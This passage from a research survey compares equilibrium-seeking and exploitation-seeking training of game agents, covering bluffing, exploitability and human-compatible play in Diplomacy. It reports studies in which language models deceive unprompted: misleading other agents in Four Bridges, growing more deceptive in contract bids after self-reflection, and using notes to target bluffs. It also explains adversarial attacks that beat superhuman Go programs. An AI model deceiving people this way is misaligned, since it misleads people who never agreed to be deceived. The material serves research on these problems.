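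Both bluffs still mislead the person. Someone who folds a queen to a jack has lost the pot through a false impression, even if the agent treats everyone this way. A defender of equilibrium play can answer that the impression is accurate on average. At the equilibrium rates, a quarter of the bets that a queen faces are bluffs, so a player who knows the strategy can lose a hand without being wrong about the odds. This is a good answer for people who know the rate, but a much weaker one for a newcomer who thinks that a bet always means a king. That newcomer loses no more on average by folding every queen than by calling, but folds because of a false belief about how the agent plays.

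Treating everyone alike also doesn't make deception acceptable outside a game. Suppose a car dealer lies to one customer in three, chosen at random, by saying that another buyer is on the way. The dealer knows nothing about anyone's weaknesses, but these customers never agreed to a bluffing game. Poker players, by contrast, expect opponents to study their habits, and many would consider a bluff that exploits those habits good play. The training objective affects whether an agent tailors its deception to particular people, but whether those people have accepted being deceived depends on the setting.

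### DeepNash's bluffs

DeepNash, the Stratego program trained toward equilibrium, bluffed in several ways against people on Gravon. Perolat and colleagues describe three examples:

- The program chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if it were the 10, the strongest. The opponent attacked it with the Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy.
- In another game the unrevealed piece really was the 10. The opponent apparently took its advance for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it.
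- The program moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might move a Spy. The threat helped it capture a 5 with its 7 a few moves later.

DeepNash's training did not reward it for misleading anyone. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the moves that way. They also inferred the opponents' beliefs from the moves.

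The second example shows why deception in general needs mixed behaviour. The 10 could pass for a weak piece because weak pieces sometimes advance the same way. The program varies its starting layouts for a similar reason. It can produce billions of layouts and occasionally leaves its flag without the usual protection of bombs, which makes the flag harder to find in other games.

These bluffs are general in that DeepNash had no record of the person it was facing. Perolat and colleagues give no bluffing rates, so their examples show that an equilibrium-trained agent deceives people but not how often.

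### Whether equilibrium methods bluff less

*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) counted bluffs by both kinds of learner. One agent used counterfactual regret minimisation and the other used a deep Q-network, a reinforcement learner that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The two trained against each other for 100,000 hands of Leduc hold'em with a full deck, then played 100,000 more while the researchers logged their actions.

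The regret-minimising agent attempted more bluffs than the Q-network. Its opponent folded to 36% or 37% of them, and the Q-network's opponent folded to 34% or 39%, depending on how the researchers identified a bluff. Začiragić and colleagues suggest that an equilibrium-driven agent has to bluff to stay unpredictable, while the Q-network bluffs only when it estimates that a bluff will be profitable.

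That explanation fits Kuhn poker, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The researchers changed the regret-minimising method so that it took the Q-network's current play as given, so both agents were learning to beat one particular opponent. They also acknowledge that training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play. Their simpler test counted every raise with an unpaired card below a ten as a bluff, although some of those raises may have been reasonable bets. At most, the result is a reason not to assume that equilibrium methods produce fewer bluffs.

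### Poker agents that keep notes

A raw count of bluffs also doesn't distinguish general from targeted deception. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, counted the two separately. They had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas hold'em for 100 hands a session. Some agents could keep notes between hands, and some received advice on poker strategy. Each combination ran for five sessions.

Lin and Hou classed a raise with a weak hand as a simple bluff if it had nothing to do with who the opponent was. A bluff counted as model-based if the agent made it because it predicted that this opponent would fold. The table gives the share of hands with at least one bluff of each type:

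| Notes | Poker advice | Simple bluffs | Model-based bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

In one case, an agent noted that a player called Doyle folded to aggression in the third betting round. It later raised three times in a row with a nine and a six and made him fold. Nobody had trained these agents to exploit anyone at poker, but keeping notes was enough for them to add bluffs aimed at particular players to their general bluffing. A developer who adds memory to an agent could therefore lose one of the main benefits claimed for equilibrium training.

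The split between 0% and the other figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Lin and Hou forbade the agents without notes from creating any files, which removed the most obvious place for a model of an opponent to appear. They also told agents without poker advice to "track opponents", so the opponent modelling was not entirely spontaneous. All the players were copies of one model, which also rated the agents' notes, and GPT-4o checked only a sample of those ratings.

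The notes were also often wrong. Agents gave their opponents 56 labels, of which 55% pointed in the right direction. That is not distinguishable from chance, although stronger labels tended to go with more unusual play. The agents with notes departed more often from a chart of cautious opening play, but that chart is not an equilibrium strategy. The study therefore shows more clearly that agents tried to target weaknesses than that they succeeded.

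### Deception without instructions

A poker bet misleads without stating anything false. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) distinguish lying, intentionally stating something false, from deception, which is any statement or action meant to mislead for advantage. They had 18 language models play a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. Models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks were better impostors than the rest, but no better at catching impostors. The models date from early 2025, but the imbalance matters to anyone who hopes AI systems will protect people from deception by other AI systems.

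Impostors need to deceive to win, but *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which agents can win without deceiving. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents who share one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the death room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information.

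If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out, two agents score 2 and two score 1, an average of 1.5. If one agent enters the death room and the other three take a food room each, those three score 2. One agent's mistake therefore raises each other agent's score by half a point on average, while the group's total falls from 6 to 5.

Casey and colleagues tested eight frontier models as the informed agent, in 49 games each. They classed 73% of the games as deceptive, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Their broad definition includes staying silent, which was Grok's most common behaviour, in 69% of its games. The two Claude models were more active, with Opus 5 proposing the death room to another agent in 90% of its games and Fable 5 in 82%. Outright false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge were the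 main feature of only one of the 392 games.

The prompt did not tell the models to deceive, but it did tell them to maximise their score and that their information was secret. Deception gained them little. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of games, and this rate differed only slightly between honest and deceptive behaviour. Honest warnings often failed because the other agents doubted them.

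The researchers then told all the agents that one of them knew the location, without changing the payoffs. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus 5. Casey and colleagues suspect that the others' questions forced the informed agent to either disclose what it knew or lie. The number of games with outright false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the agent denied having the information. A separate warning to the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Opus 5's deception rate, which fell to 76%.

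Training for honesty also reduced deception, but it made the agent less successful at the game. Qwen3.6-27B originally deceived in 86% of its games. That fell to 6% after training on honest answers under adversarial pressure, and to zero when researchers steered its internal activations strongly toward honesty. Its chance of getting a food room to itself fell from 80% to 37% with the training and to 27% with the steering. Casey and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the other agents in this test, which were faster and more willing to believe warnings.

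None of these models had trained on Four Bridges, so the rates show how a model may behave in a game before equilibrium-seeking or exploitation-seeking training begins.

### Deception under competition

Competition can increase existing deception. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities and costs. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bidders' statements, and an auditor, which could compare those statements with the profiles.

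After a session, each bidder reviewed what had happened, including its rival's moves, and rewrote its own instructions once. Its underlying model did not change. These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Win rate, before → after | Turns with deceptive content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
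| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |

Both figures rose for every model, but this doesn't prove that the extra deception won the contracts. Bidders told to reflect on honest strategies also won often, and Gemini won every contract that way. But about 40% of these bidders' turns still contained deception, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided reflection. Ying and colleagues define this measure as a count of deceptive claims, yet they interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires.

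They also conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies cannot displace once it is common. A single rewrite can't establish that, because the test requires many rounds in which honest bidders have a chance to take over.

The bidders' lies were mostly general, since an exaggerated claim about one's own abilities can work on any client. But the client had not agreed to a bluffing game, and an equilibrium between bidders would be defined by their payoffs, not the client's. If the client's way of choosing stays fixed and lying improves a bidder's chances whatever the rival does, both bidders lie at equilibrium.

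## Whether trained agents reach the equilibrium they aim at

An agent's exploitability determines how much of the minimax guarantee it keeps. Developers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games. They can't do this for a neural network trained on a large game, so they have to search for an opponent that beats it. If they find none, they may have searched badly.

### Exact measurements

To calculate exploitability exactly, a program holds the agent's strategy fixed and works backwards from the end of the game. For each situation the opponent can distinguish, it weights the possible hidden facts by how likely the agent's play makes them, then picks the opponent's action with the best average result. Many published figures come from tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 of these situations. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for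 Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that does the calculation in under two minutes for five games with about 6 to 27 million situations each. The games are one dice game and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

They then compared seven learning methods over 7,000 training runs. Exploitability is a perfect attacker's average score when it plays each side half the time, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1. At the maximum of 1, the attacker wins every game.

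Some methods with strong theoretical guarantees did badly. Policy-Space Response Oracles, which trains a new best responder at every step, had a median exploitability of about 0.99 or higher across 50 settings in each of the four board games. Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method behind DeepNash, did better, but it usually did worse than three general-purpose methods, which use self-play, limit the size of each update and reward varied play.

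One of the three, magnetic mirror descent, ended with an exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a version of hidden Hex. In a game without draws, 0.20 means that a perfect attacker wins 60% of the time. The best solvers that store a table of every situation reached about 0.001 or less in the same games, but Stratego has too many situations to store in a table.

The bonus for varied play made a large difference. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Two developers could both truthfully say they trained an agent by self-play, even if one agent was far more exploitable than the other.

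The ranking of methods is less certain than the measurements. Four of the five games are similar, and Rudolph and colleagues tested the original versions of several methods that others have since improved. They also stopped each run after 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability would keep falling.

### Estimates in large games

In larger games, training an attacker against an agent sometimes gives a useless lower bound on the agent's exploitability. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports negative exploitabilities for some agents measured this way in a resource-allocation game. True exploitability can never be negative, so the attackers must have done worse than equilibrium play would have.

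They had a similar problem in full-size two-player no-limit hold'em. Their agent played about evenly with Slumbot, an improved version of the program that won the 2018 computer poker competition. A standard poker-specific attack lost about 1.62 big blinds per hand to the agent. That is worse than folding every hand, which would lose at most 0.75, so its failure is almost no evidence of how exploitable the agent is.

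Playing an agent against a strong near-equilibrium program doesn't solve the problem either. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program trained by self-play. It had beaten Slumbot, another poker program, by 0.194 big blinds per hand. The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 0.16 big blinds per hand after an adjustment for luck. GPT-4 lost 1.36, about twice as much as a player who always folded. These results date from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

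GPT-5.3's loss of 0.16 is also a lower bound on its exploitability. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it profits when they choose an action that equilibrium play never uses, but not when they choose the right actions in the wrong proportions. In Kuhn poker, for example, a second player who never bluffs loses nothing extra to an equilibrium opponent, even though that player's exploitability is 1/9 of a chip per hand.

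Provost and colleagues found signs that the language models make many errors of this second kind. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best starting hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. They consider the models "likely highly exploitable", but their benchmark cannot measure how exploitable they are.

### Attackers that beat self-play agents

A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. In a 2020 paper, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers, called adversarial policies, against simulated humanoid robots that had learned a zero-sum contest by self-play. The attackers could often win just by causing small changes in how their victims moved. But the victims were below human level, so they may have lost because they were not very good yet.

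*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play and is far better than any human. The paper's attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

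The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which a simple rule prevented. The second lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo's strength depends partly on its number of "visits", the positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker is otherwise weak at Go and loses to amateurs.

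People can repeat the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from game records and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server, and 6 wins in 9 games against another program, Leela Zero. Pelrine also beat the KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the attack against several Go programs.

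Go players had used KataGo as an opponent and study tool since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Strong humans can play against an agent for years and miss a weakness that a trained attacker finds. Ataraxos's 20 games against Niemeijer were a much shorter test, even though he was free to adapt.

KataGo is an imperfect test case for equilibrium-seeking training because, although idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, its training had no specific mechanism to ensure that it did. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that a program that plays only against its equals may learn a way of judging positions that works in those games but fails badly on rings.

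### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against networks trained this way. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved networks and tested two defences of their own.

One was an arms race, in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other's latest version for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which may focus too much on local patterns, with a different design named a vision transformer. The table shows how attackers did against each defence:

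| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

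In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are all variants of the ring. A human sees only subtle differences between them and can defend against all of them about equally easily, but the defended programs did not generalise from one to the next.

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% when the defender searched with 512 visits to 4% when it used 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that extra search also helped the December 2023 version of KataGo, reducing the ring attacker's win rate to 27% at 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, the final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against.

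So it's fairly easy to defend against a known attack, but much harder to defend against new ones. Commenting on *Beyond the Board* on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's developer attributed this to the huge number of different ring fights, and said that an attacker has little pressure to look for others once it finds one that works. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and later ones may be more robust.

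Both research teams suggest that methods designed to find equilibria, such as DeepNash's algorithm or Policy-Space Response Oracles, might discover and remove such weaknesses. In exact measurements by Rudolph and colleagues, however, those two methods usually produced more exploitable agents than generic self-play did. The games in that study are much smaller than Go and the runs were short, so the idea still needs a direct test.

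### Profiting from a no-regret learner

In a general-sum game, a learning rule can work as intended and still leave an agent exploitable by others. Regret matching is one of the "no-regret" rules, which shrink an agent's average regret toward zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, that is enough for the minimax guarantee.

If the other player settles on one action, a no-regret agent will learn the best response to it. The other player can therefore pick the action whose best response suits them most. Economists call the result a Stackelberg outcome, in which one player commits first and the other responds. In a zero-sum game, committing first gains a player nothing over the value of the game, but in a general-sum game it can leave that player better off.

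In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) give the example of two firms that each choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total production, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. At equilibrium, each firm produces 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each earns 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/36.

Now suppose the first firm produces 1/4 in every round, while the second leaves its decisions to a no-regret agent. The agent learns to produce 1/8, its best response. The price falls to 5/8, so the first firm earns 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, more than at equilibrium. The second firm's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/64.

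Kolumbus and Nisan study what happens when both firms use no-regret agents. The first firm's owner can get the same extra profit by lying to its own agent. If the owner reports a cost of 3/8 instead of 1/2, the agent settles on producing 1/4. When both owners do this, they end up reporting 2/5, and each earns only 1/50, less than if both had been honest. (Their customers benefit, because the price falls to 3/5.)

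They also prove a more general result for games in which one player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other does. If that player's committing first would lead to a different outcome from the ordinary equilibrium, the player can gain by misreporting their payoffs to their own agent, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

The second firm's agent has low regret throughout, because no other fixed quantity would have earned it more against what the first firm produced. Its owner could check its regret every day without learning that a competitor was steering it. The shaper that limited its partner to 0.10 a round in the prisoner's dilemma exploited a learner in a similar way. A developer can prevent this steering by freezing the agent's strategy, but opponents can then study that strategy for weaknesses, as they did with KataGo.

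### Adversaries in cooperative games

Attackers are a poor test of an agent that is supposed to cooperate. In a cooperative game, the players share a reward, so an attacker trained to minimise its partner's reward learns to ruin the game for both. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

In a simplified version of their example, the agent chooses A or B, and its partner chooses C, D or E. Both earn 1 for A with C or B with D, and 0 for A with D or B with C. If the partner plays E, both lose 1 whatever the agent does. An ordinary attacker always plays E, so the agent learns nothing because it has no good reply.

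Lauffer and colleagues require the attacker to be rational, meaning that its strategy must be a best response to at least one strategy a partner might use. That rules out E. If the agent always plays A, the worst rational partner plays D, which is the best response to B. The agent can learn from this to play B more often. It ends up playing A and B half the time each, and averages 0.5 with any rational partner.

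In larger games, nobody can check this condition directly, so their method, rational policy gradient, adds a third agent named a manipulator. Training takes place in three linked steps:

1. The attacker trains only to score well with the manipulator, which keeps it rational.
2. The manipulator looks ahead to how the attacker will learn from playing with it, as in opponent shaping.
3. It then adjusts its own play so that the attacker learns habits that work badly with the agent under test.

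The researchers discard the manipulator after training. In a zero-sum game, hurting the opponent is already rational, so the extra condition changes nothing.

In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals in a small kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational attacker. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around each other. The attacker moved counterclockwise, which is equally sensible, and the two kept blocking each other.

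The agent cooperated well with its copy, but this depended on an arbitrary convention that a new partner might not share. Measuring exploitability in the usual sense would not distinguish this problem from sabotage, because any partner can lower a shared score by refusing to help.

Rational attackers are also useful in training. In a game where two players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour, an agent trained by self-play averaged 0.98 with its usual partner but 0.16 against the most effective rational attack. An agent trained against rational attackers averaged 0.93 in training and at least 0.84 under both attacks. Agents trained against an ordinary saboteur scored 0 everywhere. All the partners in these tests were programs, so the results don't show whether the more robust agents also work better with people.

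### Exploiters as a check on equilibrium claims

To support a claim that an agent is close to equilibrium in a large game, a developer needs exploitation-seeking training, in which attackers learn to beat the agent. The attackers have to train against the finished agent, because defended Go programs did well against old attackers but lost to new ones. Each result applies only to the version tested, because further training can undo it, as happened to the Qwen model that SEPO trained on Kuhn poker.

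A failed attack is better evidence that an agent is robust when the developer reports how hard the attackers tried. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much computing power it takes to train a winning attacker, whether the agent makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, and whether extra search helps it recover. Training the "gift" attack took 6% of the computing power used to train its victim, and training the new attacker that beat the nine-round defender took less than 5%.

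Thorough checks for weaknesses take a lot of computing power. In the nine-round arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. A developer with a limited budget would therefore be tempted to stop checking early, and an agent tested only against weak attackers would look just as unexploitable as one that had withstood strong ones.

Developers can build these exploiters without exploiting people. An attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo learns to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and the developer doesn't have to release it. The attacker's game records may need protection too, because Pelrine learned the ring attack from those alone.

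## Whether people can predict these agents and work with them

An agent that no attacker can beat may still be hard for people to anticipate. Someone who calls an agent predictable could mean that they can guess its next action, that they know how often it takes each action, or that they know how an encounter with it will turn out on average. The same agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, as three players of rock-paper-scissors show:

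| Agent | Next gesture | Frequencies | Average result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | A guess is right one time in three | Always 1/3 each | 0, whatever the person plays |
| Always paper | Certain | Always 100% paper | Depends on what the person plays |
| Best response to the person's past frequencies | Certain for someone who knows the agent's model, otherwise hard to guess | Change with the model | Depends on how far the person strays from the model |

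Equilibrium agents often randomise on purpose, because an opponent who can guess their next action can beat them. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best strategy in Diplomacy may have to be random, because players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. People can still predict their overall results against such an agent without guessing each action. If an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a person's wins minus losses over 100 rounds will fall between −16 and +16 about 95% of the time, however they play.

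A best responder can change its behaviour completely in reply to a tiny change in its opponent's play. Suppose a person plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each. The best response is to always play paper, for an average gain of 0.01 a round. If the person shifts to 34% paper and 33% each of rock and scissors, the best response is to always play scissors, for the same gain. An agent that estimates these shares from the last 100 gestures will typically misjudge each by nearly 5 percentage points, so chance alone will make it switch even if the person's tendencies stay the same.

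The switch hardly affects the person's score here, since they lose about 0.01 a round either way. It would matter much more if they were partners and had to fit their own action to the agent's, like two drivers on a narrow road. (Not every equilibrium agent randomises, and not every best responder is jumpy. When one action is clearly better than the rest, both play it every time.)

### Why a partner's mistakes are different

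The minimax guarantee holds because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show how this fails when the agent and the person are partners. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and picks a branch worth 3, but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. The agent picks a branch worth 8 if the person continues correctly, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

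Two agents that train together can also settle on conventions that work between them but that nobody else would understand. Carroll and colleagues mention programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to give the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that their partner's newest card was playable. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which needs to follow human drivers' conventions instead of whatever solution it found in self-play.

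### DORA: superhuman with two players, weak with seven

The board game Diplomacy tests how well players both compete and cooperate. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack order. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they propose alliances through their moves. An average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%.

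Gray and colleagues built SearchBot, an agent for this version, on top of a model trained on 46,148 online games to imitate people. Each turn, SearchBot computes an approximate equilibrium among the actions that are most likely under the model. It scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people and ranked 17th of 901 players on the website.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then dropped the human data. Their agent, DORA, learned by self-play alone, computing an approximate equilibrium on every turn and using a version of double oracle to discover new actions. They first tried it on a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. Top players of that version could practise against DORA as much as they liked. It still averaged 87% over 26 official games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. (An attacker trained against DORA won 90.5%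 of its games, so this is another superhuman agent that is far from unexploitable.)

In the seven-player game, each agent's score depended on the other players. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot scored 11.0%, which is below average, but one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker imitation program, DORA scored 22.8% and SearchBot scored 49.4%.

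Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA a second time with a different random seed and put one copy from each run in games with six copies from the other. The single copies scored 7.5% and 3.2%. The two agents had the same algorithm, payoffs and amount of training, but they still could not play well together, probably because the seven-player game has many equilibria. If two players move against a third, it may not matter which of them attacks and which supports, but it matters a great deal that they agree. Self-play settles each such question arbitrarily, so two runs can settle it differently.

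DORA therefore fails mostly because the people and the human-like programs can't anticipate its orders, and because its plans rest on wrong assumptions about theirs.

### piKL: equilibrium search with a pull toward human play

Jacob and colleagues proposed a remedy named piKL, which charges a player for departing from human habits. Each player in the search maximises

U(π) − λ × Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)]

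where U(π) is the player's expected payoff from strategy π against the others' current strategies, τ is a model that imitates people, and the sum runs over all actions a. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets its price. DeepNash's training includes a charge of the same form, but in piKL the reference stays fixed, because the bias toward human play is the point.

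If the other players' strategies stay the same, the best strategy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff. Suppose people choose A 80% of the time and B 20%, and B's expected payoff is 0.1 higher. With λ at 1, the agent plays B 22% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ at 0.1, it plays B 40% of the time, and with λ at 0.01, it nearly always plays B.

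The penalty also removes the sudden switches. When a shift of one percentage point changes the person's favourite gesture from rock to paper, an ordinary best responder raises its share of scissors from 0 to 100%. With a uniform τ and λ = 0.1, the penalised agent raises its share only from 30% to 37%.

Staying close to human habits makes an agent easier to exploit, but in two-player zero-sum games there is a known limit to how much. Jacob and colleagues prove that once the search settles, neither player can gain more than λ × log(1/p) by changing strategy, where λ is the weight on staying close to the human model and p is the smallest probability that model gives any action. If λ is 0.1 and p is 25%, the limit is about 0.14.

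To test how human the resulting play is, Jacob and colleagues checked how often the agent's most likely move was the one a person had actually made. In chess and Go they used a standard search method that has a similar pull toward the human model built in. The table gives the best of the five settings they tried:

| Players whose moves the program predicts | Imitation alone | Imitation plus search |
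|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

Search made the agents much stronger but only slightly better at predicting people. With some settings, the agent won more than 90% of games against the imitation model and still predicted people better than that model did. Search improved predictions most for the strongest chess players, perhaps because they plan further ahead.

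In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty for departing from human play, and predicted human orders about 6% better. DORA's most likely order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time. An agent that started from human play and then improved through self-play matched it 37.8% of the time, so starting from human data is not enough to keep an agent close to human play.

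This section is about whether people can predict the agents, but these figures measure how well the agents predict people. The two are probably related, since a person can anticipate a human-like partner by considering what they would do in its place. But Jacob and colleagues did not ask anyone to forecast an agent's moves, and an agent that matches half of human moves could still surprise people badly with the other half.

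### Diplodocus: between equilibrium, imitation and best response

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built piKL into self-play training and produced an agent named Diplodocus. They also separated two numbers that piKL had treated as one, the λ that the search assumes for everybody and the λ that the agent uses for its own move. Changing them separately gives a whole family of agents:

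| λ assumed for everybody | λ for the agent's own move | Resulting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Equilibrium |
| Very high | Very high | Imitation of people |
| Very high | Zero | Best response to imitation |
| A range from low to high | Low | Diplodocus |

The range reflects uncertainty about the other players, some of whom may follow human habits closely while others calculate more. Diplodocus computes what such a mixed group would do, then chooses a strong reply. On the first turn it uses a higher λ, so its openings look more like human players' openings.

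The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the range of λ during training. BRBot is the best response to imitation, trained with the other six players following the human model:

| Agent | Average score with people (± standard error) | Rank among 43 regular players | Average score among programs |
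|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% |

The two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' lead over BRBot in games with people is smaller than its margin of error, but the agents clearly beat BRBot in games among programs. The researchers suggest that BRBot was fitted too closely to the imitation model, which blunders more than people do.

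This tournament comes close to a direct test of the two kinds of training with human players. BRBot, the exploitation-seeking agent, scored 10 percentage points more than DORA, the equilibrium-seeking one, a gap of about twice its standard error. But BRBot's training used human data and DORA's did not, so the gap may be due more to the data than to the training target. Two other equilibrium-seeking agents help to separate these explanations, although they played only against programs. One started from human play and scored 15%, below BRBot's 18%. The other started the same way but kept choosing from human-like actions throughout its training, and scored 20%. An equilibrium-seeking agent can therefore do at least as well as a best responder among human-like programs, as long as its training keeps it close to human play.

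The scores also don't show how the agents treated people, so the researchers asked three Diplomacy experts to judge 28 games each, seven per agent, without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the partner they would most like to have. They disagreed about which version was better. One found Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another found it very weak.

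All three experts criticised the way BRBot cooperated. One wrote that it signalled friendship to every other player at once, which seemed "a little duplicitous" because it was "still inclined to stab when the opportunity presents itself". One might expect this behaviour from training against imitation players, who never learn to distrust anyone. However, this is only one expert's impression of seven games, and betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy.

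DORA had the opposite problem. The experts said it picked fights with several neighbours at once and misjudged how people would react. One said it did not account for vindictiveness and repeatedly left itself open to a neighbour's attack.

One expert found Diplodocus-Low "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances" and thought that an opponent could exploit this, but still liked working with it. Another expert thought that Diplodocus-High would frustrate any neighbour it was attacking, because it committed to alliances without considering who was willing to work with it.

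### Overcooked: training against a model of people

In Diplomacy, partners are also rivals. Carroll and colleagues used a game without that rivalry, a simplified version of Overcooked in which both cooks get the same reward for each onion soup they deliver.

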